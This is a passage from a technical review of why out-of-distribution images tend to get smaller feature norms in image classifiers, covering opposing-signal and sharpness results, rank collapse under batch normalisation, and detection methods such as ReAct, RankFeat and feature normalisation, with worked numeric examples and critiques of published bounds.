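The target is higher for both kinds of outlier, but a linear network can't take absolute values. Any b_o that raises the output for positive outliers lowers it equally for negative ones, so the best b_o is zero. When all entries of b_o are equal, the loss is

L = ½‖cb − β‖² + ½α(c²‖b_o‖² + 1)

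and its curvature with respect to b_o is αc². A larger c, the weight of the second layer, makes the loss more sensitive to b_o, even if b_o is already zero.

Both theorems assume gradient flow and a sufficiently large α. The first is that sharpness starts between α and 3α and then falls exponentially, along with b_o, as the network stops using the opposing feature. The second is that sharpness later climbs to at least ⅝‖β‖α.

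The behaviour of c explains both phases. With the starting values Rosenfeld and Risteski assume, gradient flow keeps c² equal to ‖b‖² + ‖b_o‖², so c² falls as b_o vanishes. Fitting the ordinary part then requires c‖b‖ = ‖β‖, which raises c² to ‖β‖. For example, if d₁ = d₂ = 100 and ‖β‖ = 10, c² starts at 1, drops to about ½ and then climbs towards 10.

At the theorem's lower bound, gradient descent becomes unstable if its learning rate exceeds 2/(⅝‖β‖α), and b_o should then oscillate with growing amplitude. Rosenfeld and Risteski saw these oscillations in simulations but did not prove that they occur.

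The theorems concern sharpness and don't explain why the feature norm grows. Under gradient flow, an outlier's contribution to the hidden activation in the linear model, b_oᵀx_o, shrinks towards zero, while the norms of the colour blocks in the VGG-11 grew. A likely reason is that sky is partly useful for predicting "plane", whereas the linear model's opposing feature is of no use to a linear network. Rosenfeld and Risteski name the lack of partly useful signals as a limitation of the model.

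### A direction in weight space

The "top eigenvector" in this work is the leading eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, not a dominant direction of activations. It has one entry per weight, about 11 million in a ResNet-18, while the final feature vector has 512 coordinates, so an activation vector cannot be projected onto it. In the ResNet-18, Rosenfeld and Risteski found that after the first few training steps nearly all of this eigenvector lay in the weights of the first convolutional layer, far from the final features.

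The size of a gradient depends partly on the size of the activations. For a fully connected layer with input h, the gradient of one example's loss with respect to the weights has norm ‖δ‖‖h‖, where δ is the error signal that reaches the layer's output. An activation vector of norm 40 with an error signal of norm 0.001 gives a gradient of norm 0.04, while an activation vector of norm 5 with an error signal of norm 0.5 gives a gradient of norm 2.5. An image that the network classifies correctly and confidently can therefore have a very large activation norm but hardly affect training, because its error signal is small.

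### Later tests of opposing signals

In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) tested which examples dominate the sharpest direction in weight space. They trained a small network to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR-10 and made 50 artificial outliers by moving images far from their class average, along the line between the two averages. When training reached the edge of stability, they split each run in two and halved the learning rate in one copy. In the copy that stayed at the edge, the loss fell faster on the outliers but more slowly on typical images.

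This effect depended on the outliers' shared direction as well as their distance. When Kwag and colleagues moved each outlier equally far but in its own random direction, the group's influence on the sharpest direction fell about tenfold and most of its advantage disappeared. For unaltered images, the rank correlation between distance from the class average and alignment with the sharpest direction was −0.11 before the edge of stability and 0.39 at the edge. This supports the idea that a shared strong feature gives a few examples outsized influence. However, the effect weakened with more classes. The experiments also measured gradients and losses, so they don't confirm the link to activation norms.

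Evidence from language models fits the account less well. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and measured how much the changes in loss on individual tokens cancel out. Their measure is 0 if all the losses move in the same direction and 1 if the changes cancel completely. It rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 when progress slowed early in training, which by itself makes the overall improvement ten times smaller.

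Opposition between examples was therefore strong, but sharpness peaked before the slowdown and then fell. Mircea and colleagues conclude that rising sharpness did not cause the opposition. However, they measured sharpness along the direction of each weight update, which may not be the sharpest one, and their measure covers all tokens, not just small groups of outliers. The result suggests that opposing gradients can arise without rising sharpness, but it doesn't refute Rosenfeld and Risteski's findings for images.

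### A lone point in an untrained network

One input can also end up far from the others in a network that hasn't been trained. In *Batch Normalization Decomposed*, Nachum, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) studied fully connected networks with random weights. Each layer multiplies the batch by a weight matrix, subtracts the batch mean from each coordinate and applies ReLU. After enough layers, the representations of all but one of the inputs in a batch form a tight cluster, and the remaining one lies far away in a perpendicular direction. This happened with every batch they tried.

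These networks use only part of batch normalisation. They recentre each coordinate but do not divide it by its standard deviation.

A simplified version of the network, which Nachum and colleagues also analyse, shows how the separation starts. Each coordinate feeds two units, one with weight 1 and one with weight −1. Suppose a batch consists of the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14, whose mean is 4. The unit with weight 1 gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the other gives 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Another layer repeats the process on both coordinates:

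| Input | After one layer | After two layers | Norm after two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 4) | (0, 2, 2, 0) | 2.8 |
| 1 | (0, 3) | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 2.2 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 2.0 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 2.2 |
| 14 | (10, 0) | (8, 0, 0, 2) | 8.2 |

The extreme input pulls the mean towards itself, so the other four inputs lie on the opposite side of the mean. ReLU then sets all four to zero in one coordinate and the extreme input to zero in the other.

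Nachum and colleagues prove that as the number of layers in this simplified network grows, the activations for a batch of n different numbers all end up pointing in the same direction, except those for the smallest and largest numbers. Each of the aligned activations has a norm at most 3/(n − 2) times that of the activation for one of the two extreme inputs. In a batch of 128, that extreme input's activation therefore has a norm at least 42 times as large as any of the aligned ones.

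For ordinary random weights, they prove only that the final arrangement is stable. The reason is visible in the arithmetic. If n − 1 points sit at ν and one sits at x₁, subtracting the mean leaves

(n − 1)/n · (x₁ − ν) for the lone point

−1/n · (x₁ − ν) for each of the others

The vectors for the lone point and the cluster point in opposite directions, and one is n − 1 times as long as the other. After multiplication by the random weights, each unit is positive for either the lone point or the cluster, but not both. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the two outputs are perpendicular, and their lengths still differ by a factor of about n − 1.

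The lone point also determines the dominant direction of its batch. If it has norm 1 and the 127 others each have norm 1/127, it holds 127/128 (99.2%) of the batch's energy. The top right singular vector of the uncentred batch is then exactly the lone point's direction.

The lone point is typically the input that starts with the largest norm, so a modest difference in scale can decide which input it is. The same image might be the lone point in one batch and part of the cluster in another. If the batch is symmetric, no input stands out at first, and the random weights eventually determine which one becomes the lone point. A detector that flagged the longest vector in such a network would mark an input as unusual in every batch, even if all the inputs were ordinary.

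Full batch normalisation, which includes rescaling, weakens the collapse. Nachum and colleagues found that it left typical angles of about 75 degrees between the vectors after 30 layers, so the inputs had not gathered in one direction. *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* (2020) gives a related result for networks without ReLU. Without normalisation, these networks collapse to a single direction. Rescaling keeps their activations spread over many directions by amplifying small variations in the data and reducing the largest one.

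Once training ends and the constants of batch normalisation are fixed, the other inputs in a batch no longer affect an image's activation norm.

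## Why image classifiers often give familiar inputs the larger norms

In many image classifiers, unfamiliar images have smaller feature norms than familiar ones, although a strong learned feature can give an image a large norm even when few training images have that feature. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Discrepancy in Feature Statistic for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the difference in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The network's final features come out of a ReLU and are never negative, so their sum is also the L1 norm. This sum is about 862 for the average training image, while the estimates for four out-of-distribution datasets ranged from 644 for plant photographs to 759 for pictures of places.

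To get upper estimates for the OOD figures, Guan and colleagues used a fitted distribution more skewed than the data, so the true gap may be wider. The two groups still overlap a great deal. Scoring images by average feature value alone gave an AUROC of 87.08% and an FPR95 of 44.68% over the four sets, so nearly half of the OOD images were misclassified as familiar. Feature norms also vary strongly, and Müller and Hein link this variation to the uneven results of distance-based detectors across models.

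One explanation starts from the logit, the score that a classifier gives each class before it converts the scores into probabilities:

logit_k = ‖f‖ ‖w_k‖ cos θ_k

Here f is the feature vector, w_k is the weight vector of class k, and θ_k is the angle between them. If w_k has length 1 and cos θ_k is 0.8, lengthening f from 5 to 10 raises the logit from 4 to 8. The usual loss, cross-entropy, pushes the probability of the right class towards 1. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* points out that this rewards long feature vectors for training images.

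That can't be the whole explanation. Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Its feature norms fell during training, but in-distribution images still had larger norms than out-of-distribution ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) had reported the same pattern in models trained only to match the direction of a word vector. The length of the output didn't affect their loss, but misclassified and out-of-distribution images still had shorter output vectors than correctly classified ones.

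### The norm as the confidence of a hidden classifier

Park and colleagues show that the L1 norm can equal the largest logit of a simplified classifier. For a given image, each ReLU unit is either on or off, so if we ignore biases, the layers after a hidden layer act as a single matrix C. The logits are then Ca, where a is the hidden layer's activation vector. For the last hidden layer, C is the output layer's weight matrix.

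Park and colleagues then replace every positive entry of C with 1 and every other entry with −1. The new matrix B defines the hidden classifier, whose logits are Ba. Each logit adds the activations that count for a class and subtracts those that count against it.

Suppose a = (4, 0, 3, 0), which has an L1 norm of 7, and two classes have the binarised weights (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1, −1). The hidden logits are 4 + 3 = 7 and −4 + 3 = −1. The larger one equals the norm because both active units have weight 1 for the first class. For any class k with binarised weights b_k, the theorem bounds the gap:

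0 ≤ ‖a‖₁ − b_k·a ≤ (largest |aᵢ|) × ‖sign(a) − b_k‖₁

The sign function maps zero to −1. For the second class, the gap is 8 and the bound is 4 × 4 = 16. When the signs of *a* match b_k exactly, the bound is zero and the norm equals the hidden logit.

Three conditions must hold for OOD images to have smaller norms. Training has to align the signs for ID images, so that their norms match their largest hidden logits. The hidden classifier has to be less confident on OOD images. The gap between the norm and the largest hidden logit has to be small for OOD images too. Park and colleagues take the second condition from earlier theory about classifier confidence, which requires its own regularity conditions. The theorem therefore explains small norms by low confidence without showing why confidence is low.

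The condition on the gap can fail even when confidence is low. With the same weights, the vector (2, 2, 2, 2) has a hidden logit of 0 for both classes, but its L1 norm is 8, more than the confident image's 7. The L2 norm gives large activations more weight and would rank this pair correctly, with 4 for this vector and 5 for the confident image. Park and colleagues extend their result to the L2 norm with a general inequality. However, the L1 norm of a vector with 512 coordinates can be from 1 to about 23 times its L2 norm, so the two norms can easily rank similar images differently.

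A test of the theory used a network with five fully connected hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10. The hidden classifiers became more accurate and more confident, and the gap between the norm and the largest hidden logit narrowed. In a ResNet-18, the largest hidden logit detected OOD images with an AUROC of 94.22%, compared with 92.40% for the L1 norm. Complete alignment would have made the two scores identical.

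### What different labels do to the norm

The theorem doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the same CIFAR-10 images with five kinds of label, and used the L1 norm of the last hidden layer to detect images from six other datasets.

| Labels | Norm separates OOD images from training images | Separation carries over to new ID images |
|---|---|---|
| True classes | Yes | Yes |
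| One label per image, shared by altered copies of it | Yes | Yes |
| One label per image, no altered copies | Yes | No |
| One of two labels, assigned at random | Yes | No |
| The same label for every image | No | No separation to carry over |

Random labels are unrelated to what the images show, so the network can only memorise them. It still gave its training images larger norms than OOD images, so a large norm can be a sign that the network has memorised an image. New images from the same source will also have large norms only if the images that share a label resemble each other, as images in a true class do, and as altered copies of one photograph do.

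The network with a single label had no labels to distinguish, and its units switched on and off in nearly the same pattern for every image. Park and colleagues measured how much each unit's on/off state varied across ID images by computing its entropy. The entropy is zero for a unit that is always on and peaks at about 0.69 for a unit that is on for half of the images. In the four networks that had to distinguish labels, AUROC rose with the average entropy during training. The single-label network showed no consistent relationship between the two.

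### Counting the inactive units

An image can also match a class by leaving units inactive that count against it. The L1 norm misses this, because an inactive ReLU unit adds zero. Park and colleagues correct for it with the negative-aware norm:

negative-aware norm = ‖a‖₁ / (number of active units)

This measure is the average size of the active units. It is 3.5 for (4, 0, 3, 0) and 2 for (2, 2, 2, 2), so it is higher for the confident image, whereas the L1 norm is lower.

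How much the correction helps depends on the layer. Some networks have a projection head, a small extra network on top of the pooled features (the final feature map averaged over positions). Park and colleagues compared the two scores in both places:

| Training data and layer | AUROC of L1 norm | AUROC of negative-aware norm |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pooled features | 93.27% | 93.56% |
| CIFAR-10, projection head | 92.43% | 94.94% |
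| ImageNet, pooled features | 87.09% | 86.33% |
| ImageNet, projection head | 57.99% | 92.32% |

For the pooled ImageNet features, the L1 norm gives the same 87.08% that Guan and colleagues found for the average feature value, because that average is the L1 norm divided by a constant. The correction made this result slightly worse. In the ImageNet projection head, the plain norm was not much better than chance. On a wider group of seven OOD sets, it reached 60.35% in that layer, while ranking images only by their number of inactive units reached 84.44%. Most of the layer's information about familiarity was in which units were off, so the hidden-classifier theory does not guarantee that the norm itself will work.

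The negative-aware norm has the weaknesses of a confidence score. In the ImageNet projection head, it reached 88.09% on images of textures, while a detector based on distances between features reached 96.96%. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to overconfidence on images very unlike the training data. Layer normalisation can also remove the norm's information from a vision transformer's output, so they had to add and train a projection head before applying their score.

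### Signals that shrink from layer to layer

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference in norms by the directions of the activations. Training inputs produce activations that lie mostly in the few directions that the next weight matrix amplifies. Activations from OOD inputs lie partly outside those directions, so the matrix passes on less of their signal. This weakening accumulates over several layers until the constant biases dominate the output.

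A two-dimensional example shows the effect of one direction. Suppose the weight matrix W has singular values of 3 and 0.1, and multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.1. Three identical layers without biases then give:

| Activation vector | Share of squared norm along the amplified direction | Norm after one layer | Norm after three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100% | 3.00 | 27 |
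| (0.6, 0.8) | 36% | 1.80 | 16.2 |
| (0, 1) | 0% | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| (2, 5) | 14% | 6.02 | 54 |

The first three vectors all start with length 1. If the last layer also adds a bias of (1, 1), the output for (1, 0) becomes (28, 1), while the output for (0, 1) is (1, 1.001), which is almost entirely bias. The first layer leaves (0.6, 0.8) 40% shorter than (1, 0). Later layers don't increase this percentage because the vector already points almost entirely in the amplified direction. In a real network, the percentage can keep growing because the layers amplify different directions and have ReLUs between them.

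The last row shows that the share alone does not determine the output. Most of (2, 5) lies outside the amplified direction, but its component along that direction is twice that of (1, 0), and its final norm is also twice as large. An OOD input can therefore have a large norm if it contains a strong feature that the network has learned, even if the rest is unfamiliar.

Kang and colleagues measured both parts of the explanation. For a layer with activations φ and weight matrix W, they computed two ratios:

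norm ratio = average ‖Wφ‖² for OOD inputs / average ‖Wφ‖² for training inputs

share along the top directions = ‖projection of φ onto the top right singular vectors of W‖² / ‖φ‖²

They tested a small network trained on MNIST with rotated handwritten digits, and a ResNet-20 with noisy CIFAR-10 images. In the later layers, the norm ratio fell as the rotation or noise increased, and it fell further in deeper layers. The share along the top singular vectors also fell. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs showed the same trends on sketches and artistic renditions. The trends also appeared in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

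These measurements support the proposed mechanism, but they are averages over whole datasets, so individual OOD images may still have large norms. The second ratio also divides by the length of φ, so it can't distinguish a vector like (2, 5) from a shorter one in the same direction.

### What the theory assumes

Kang and colleagues analyse two-class ReLU networks without biases, assuming gradient flow and a network deeper and wider than the task requires. They first show that training inputs must produce fairly large activations. If the network separates the classes with a margin of at least γ, and the layers after a given layer can lengthen a vector by at most a factor of C, then the activation norm at that layer must be at least γ/C. For example, if γ = 1 and C = 4, the norm is at least 0.25.

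The result about OOD inputs relies on earlier work which found that gradient flow favours weight matrices close to rank one, meaning that each matrix amplifies essentially one direction. If the OOD activations at some layer have a component of at most ε along that direction, the size of the final output is at most about

C₀(ε + C₂^(−1/L) √((L + 1)/L))

where L is the number of layers and C₀ and C₂ are constants. The second term approaches 1 as L grows, so this bound does not become small even when ε is zero. An intermediate step in the proof has a sharper term, √(K^(2/L)(L + 1)/L − 1) with another constant K, which does approach zero. It shrinks slowly: for K = 2, it is about 0.51 with 10 layers and 0.16 with 100.

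The theorem also assumes that OOD activations have little component along the amplified direction. Kang and colleagues hypothesize this because training never adjusts the network to OOD inputs. A classifier with many classes needs more than one direction per layer to tell them apart, which gives an unfamiliar image more chances to have a component along one of those directions.

### Reversion to a constant prediction

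If only the biases remain, every OOD input should get nearly the same prediction. Kang and colleagues found that this prediction is often close to the optimal constant solution, the single answer that would minimise the training loss for a network that ignored its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this solution is the frequency of each class in the training data, or 10% each for ten equally common classes. When the researchers set the activations near the end of the network to zero, the remaining layers gave an output close to this solution.

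They tested the idea on eight datasets with convolutional networks and transformers:

| Training data | OOD data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The same kind of images with noise and other corruptions |
| ImageNet | Sketches and artistic renditions |
| Product photographs of household objects | Art, clip art and ordinary photographs of them |
| Skin lesions | Patients from other countries |
| Faces | Blurred faces |
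| Animals (living things) | Other subtypes of the same classes |
| Non-living things | Other subtypes of the same classes |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |

The unfamiliarity of each OOD set was measured by training a separate classifier to tell it from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the original network's predictions tended to be to the constant solution. Some networks predicted a standard deviation along with a number, and this standard deviation rose on unfamiliar inputs, so the outputs were not all simply shrinking towards zero.

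Reversion can make a network more cautious if the constant solution is a cautious answer. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the constant solution gives abstaining the highest predicted reward. These networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, since abstaining is never the right answer in their training data.

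### Unfamiliar inputs with larger norms

Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. The first is adversarial images, which an attacker makes by changing each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. In every layer of a digit classifier, adversarial digits had larger activation norms than the originals, and the predictions moved away from the constant solution. Kang and colleagues suggest that the attack brings the activations closer to the directions that the weights amplify.

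The second exception was a network that predicts people's ages from their faces. Blurring the photographs reduced the activation norm in one of its layers, but impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixels over the image, increased it. The network also predicted higher ages for the noisy faces, and Kang and colleagues suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A noisy face would then be like the vector (2, 5), mostly unfamiliar but with a strong component along a learned direction. The sky-coloured block that Rosenfeld and Risteski tested is a similar case.

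### Separation in earlier blocks

The norm is sometimes better measured in an earlier layer than in the final ones. In *Block Selection Method*, several CIFAR-10 classifiers gave OOD images large norms in the last block, although an earlier block separated them well from ID images. The detectors ReAct and RankFeat instead address this problem by modifying strong activations.

*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* scores an image by setting negative values in a block's feature map to zero, taking the L2 norm of each channel (the grid for one learned pattern) and averaging these norms. To choose which block of the network to use, the method cuts each training image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffles the pieces, which keeps the textures and edges but breaks up the object. For each block, it divides the original image's score by the shuffled image's score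 and averages this ratio over the training images. It then picks the block with the highest average.

Four of the six networks tested had their best ratio before the last block. In a Wide ResNet, a network with more channels per layer, the norm at the chosen block had an average FPR95 of 13.53% on six OOD sets. The best competing score in that 2023 comparison averaged 28.65%.

How the norm changes with depth depends on the image. In the CIFAR-10 networks, simple images of house numbers had small norms in every block except the last. Detailed scenes had larger norms than ID images in the early blocks, which respond to edges, and smaller norms in the deeper blocks, which respond to objects. A shallow network may therefore have too few deep blocks to separate detailed scenes. On one set of such scenes, AUROC was 83.12% for VGG-11 and 98.32% for the much deeper Wide ResNet.

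The explanation by Kang and colleagues fits the fall in the norms of detailed scenes, but not the rise for house numbers in the last block. *Block Selection Method* attributes such rises partly to residual networks adding each block's output to its input. It describes the added part in a ResNet as the output of a ReLU, which is never negative, so adding it can only increase the norm of a non-negative feature map. However, ResNets usually apply a block's last ReLU after the addition, so the added part can be negative, which makes this explanation doubtful. The order of the layers does seem to matter, since putting batch normalisation and ReLU before the convolution raised the average AUROC of a ResNet-18 from 94.36% to 95.92%.

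In contrast, Park and colleagues found that the L1 norm worked better in deeper layers. They measured layers 5, 9, 13 and 17, where the four stages of a ResNet-18 end. The block that *Block Selection Method* chose for that architecture ends at layer 15, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Training with normalised features

Another way to improve the separation is to stop the loss from rewarding length. During training, *T2FNorm* (Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, 2024) rescales every feature vector to a length of 10 before the output layer, so the network can reduce its loss only by changing the vector's direction. To score an image as ID or OOD, it skips the rescaling and uses the original length.

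They compared this with ordinary training and with LogitNorm, an earlier method that normalises the logits instead of the features. The average feature norms in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training method | ID images | OOD images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 6.16 | 5.43 | 1.13 |
| LogitNorm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 2.83 |
| Normalised features | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.01 |

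With the highest class probability as the score, normalised features reduced the average FPR95 from 53.4% to 19.7%, while accuracy on ID images stayed at about 95%. When Regmi and colleagues kept the normalisation during scoring, FPR95 rose to 48.66%, so most of the improvement came from the difference in feature length. With CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, normalised features reduced FPR95 only from 78.9% to 68.2%.

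*Simple High Quality OoD Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, 2023) found that the norm became a good measure of uncertainty when the network normalised its features in training but not in testing. Without normalisation in training, the norm was much less useful. A later version of this work, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2024), tested the method on five architectures and three in-distribution datasets.

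OOD images likely have shorter feature vectors because they lack the features that the network learned to use, as Regmi and colleagues argue. The loss ignores the length of the feature vectors, so it can't favor longer ones for ID images. This explanation agrees with the 2018 finding about models trained only on direction.

Researchers disagree about the role of neural collapse, a state late in training in which the features of each class gather tightly around their average. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, connected normalisation with both collapse and better detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) takes their result to mean that normalisation makes collapse happen early, whereas *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes near-collapsed features as harmful and normalisation as a partial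 remedy. *Don't Collapse Your Features* also found that adding a loss term to force each class into a tight cluster made detection worse, so tight clusters alone are unlikely to explain why normalisation helps.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* that normalising the logits can also cause features to collapse. They add that changing the training objective often lowers accuracy and works with only some detection scores. Their version of LogitNorm has no extra settings to tune and improves a wide range of scores.

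## When unfamiliar images produce abnormally strong activations

Unfamiliar images often have smaller feature norms than familiar ones, but some of their individual activations can be much stronger. *ReAct* found this in the final features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. All the units had similar average activations on ImageNet photographs, but on wildlife photographs from iNaturalist the averages varied much more between units, and some were very high. Three other sets of unfamiliar images showed the same skew.

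Part of this difference may come from the datasets. ImageNet covers 1,000 classes, so each unit's average mixes many kinds of images. A wildlife collection is narrower, and familiar photographs of a single class would probably also give uneven averages. Better evidence comes from limiting the strong activations and checking whether individual images become easier to tell apart.

### Clipping the strongest activations

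The method in *ReAct* replaces every final feature above a threshold c with c, computes the logits from the clipped features, and usually scores the image with the energy score:

energy score = log(e^(logit₁) + e^(logit₂) + …)

The largest logit dominates this sum, so the score is high when at least one class has a high logit. A high score counts as a sign of a familiar image.

Clipping can help even if the unfamiliar image has the shorter feature vector. Suppose a network has ten units. A familiar image activates each unit at 1, while an unfamiliar image activates the first two at 2.5 and 1.5 and the rest at 0. One class has a weight of 1 for the first two units and 0.2 for the other eight.

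| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 10 | 4 |
| L2 norm | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Logit of the class | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Logit after clipping at 1 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

The unfamiliar image has the smaller norm by either measure but the higher logit, because its activation is concentrated in the units with large weights. After clipping, the familiar image has the higher logit. The strongly activated units described in *ReAct* are therefore compatible with Guan and colleagues' finding that OOD images have a smaller sum of features in the same architecture.

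In the ResNet-50, the threshold had a large effect on the results, which are averages over four OOD datasets:

| Clipping threshold | Share of ID activations below it | FPR95 | Accuracy on ID images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 58.41% | 75.08% |
| 2.25 | 99% | 44.57% | 75.12% |
| 1.50 | 95% | 35.39% | 74.76% |
| 1.00 | 90% | 31.43% | 73.75% |
| 0.72 | 80% | 41.51% | 71.93% |
| 0.50 | 65% | 74.62% | 67.14% |

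A threshold that affects only 1% of ID activations already gives roughly half of the improvement, so a small number of very strong activations causes much of the difficulty in detecting OOD images. Lower thresholds also remove information that the network needs for familiar images. *ReAct* chose the 90% level by testing on images of random noise rather than real OOD images. The gain was much smaller for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where FPR95 fell from 35.60% to 32.91%.

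The accompanying theory treats ID activations as Gaussian values with the negative ones set to zero. It assumes that OOD activations are more variable and more skewed towards high values, so clipping lowers their average more than it lowers the ID average. Extending this result to the logits requires each class's weights to have a positive sum. *ReAct* points out that adding a constant to all the weights can ensure this without changing the predicted probabilities. However, the constant also adds a multiple of the activations' L1 norm to every logit, which changes the energy score.

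### Mismatched batch statistics

*ReAct* attributes the strong activations partly to the means and standard deviations that batch normalisation stores during training. Suppose a unit has a stored mean of 10 and a stored standard deviation of 2. On training images, its normalised values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If its inputs on a set of OOD images have a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 4, the normalised values have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.

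Another unit's inputs might average only 4 on the OOD images, which the layer turns into −3. A ReLU then sets most of that unit's values to zero. The ReLU therefore removes most of the downward shifts but keeps the upward ones, which may explain why the averages are skewed towards high values. *ReAct* does not establish what causes the skew.

To test the explanation, *ReAct* recomputed the means and standard deviations on a batch of OOD images. The uneven pattern disappeared, and the activations looked like those of ID images. Average AUROC over the four OOD sets rose from 86.17% to 97.11%, compared with 92.95% for clipping. This result is evidence about the cause, but the method can't be used as a detector because it requires knowing which images are OOD before normalising them. Part of the gain may come from processing ID and OOD images differently.

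Batch normalisation can't be the only cause, because networks with group normalisation or weight normalisation also had more erratic activations on OOD images. Neither method stores activation statistics from the training set, since group normalisation computes its statistics from each image and weight normalisation rescales the weights instead of the activations. Clipping the activations reduced average FPR95 from 66.28% to 51.58% with group normalisation and from 50.34% to 26.80% with weight normalisation.

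### The top singular value of a feature map

In *RankFeat*, Song, Sebe and Wang (2022) looked for unusually strong activations in the feature map, before the network averages it over positions. They wrote each image's map as a matrix X, with one row per channel and one column per position, and computed its singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …. OOD images tended to have a much larger s₁ than ID images, while the other singular values were similar for both. Because the rows are channels, the left singular vector u₁ is the dominant direction in activation space, and the right singular vector v₁ describes where in the image that direction appears.

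Their method, RankFeat, subtracts the top component:

X′ = X − s₁u₁v₁ᵀ

The rest of the network processes X′ as usual, and the energy score of its logits measures how familiar the image is. The subtraction changed the predicted class for most OOD images but few ID images. Song and colleagues took this as a sign that the top component largely determines the network's overconfident predictions on OOD images.

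The main test used the same four OOD datasets as in *ReAct* and a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet. The best earlier method by average FPR95 was GradNorm, which scores an image by the size of a gradient.

| Method | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | 71.03% | 82.74% |
| Clipping | 57.66% | 86.67% |
| GradNorm | 54.70% | 86.71% |
| Top component removed in block 3 | 45.80% | 90.80% |
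| Top component removed in block 4 | 39.69% | 87.84% |
| Logits of both versions averaged | 36.80% | 92.15% |
| Top two components removed in block 4 | 57.92% | 87.51% |
| Only the top component kept in block 4 | 58.49% | 86.30% |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the proposed explanation. The score computed from the top component alone had an AUROC of 86.30%, higher than that of the score from the complete map. If the top component made OOD images look familiar, this score should usually be higher for OOD images, and its AUROC should be below 50%. In this network, therefore, a larger top singular value did not generally mean a higher score.

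Song and colleagues also compared the maps' spectra with those of random matrices. In block 4, removing the top component reduced the distance between the two from 18.24 to 15.79 for OOD images and from 18.36 to 17.07 for ID images. Without that component, OOD maps are slightly more like noise than ID maps, which could help explain why their scores are lower.

### What the upper bound proves

The main theoretical argument for RankFeat is an upper bound on the score after removal. For P positions, Q classes, output weights W and biases b, Song and colleagues state it as

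score < (s₂ + s₃ + …)‖W‖∞/P + ‖b‖∞ + log Q

Here ‖W‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute weights for any class, and ‖b‖∞ is the largest absolute bias. The first steps of the derivation are correct. The energy score exceeds the largest logit by at most log Q, which is 6.9 for 1,000 classes. The largest logit can't exceed the largest absolute logit, which is at most the sum of the contributions from the remaining components and the bias, by the triangle inequality.

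The proof's next step is wrong. Averaging over positions multiplies the map by a vector m whose P entries are all 1/P, so component i contributes sᵢWuᵢ(vᵢᵀm) to the logits. The proof replaces the size of Wuᵢ(vᵢᵀm) with that of Wm, but Wm is usually undefined because W has one column per channel and m has one entry per position. Since vᵢ has length 1, vᵢᵀm can be as large as 1/√P, so the bound should have 1/√P instead of 1/P. For a map of 15 × 15 positions, this makes the term 15 times larger.

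A feature map with channels (9, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 5, 5) violates the published bound when each channel's average is used directly as the logit of one class. The map's singular values are 9 and 8.66. Removing the component with the larger singular value leaves logits of 0 and 3.75, which give an energy score of 3.77. This score is above the published bound of 2.86 but below the corrected bound of 5.02.

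Even the corrected bound doesn't explain why the method works, because it doesn't contain s₁. Removal lowers the bound more for an OOD image only because that image's bound started higher. If the other singular values are similar, as Song and colleagues found, both kinds of image end up with about the same bound. A smaller upper bound wouldn't guarantee a lower score either, since a score that can't exceed 5 may be 4 while one that can't exceed 10 may be 1. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis gives no strict guarantee about the score.

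They also argue that clipping works by lowering the same bound. Their derivation subtracts the size of the clipped part from the size of the original logits, but the triangle inequality only gives ‖a − b‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + ‖b‖. For a = 1 and b = −1, the difference has size 2, while subtracting the sizes gives 0. Such cases can occur because output weights can be negative.

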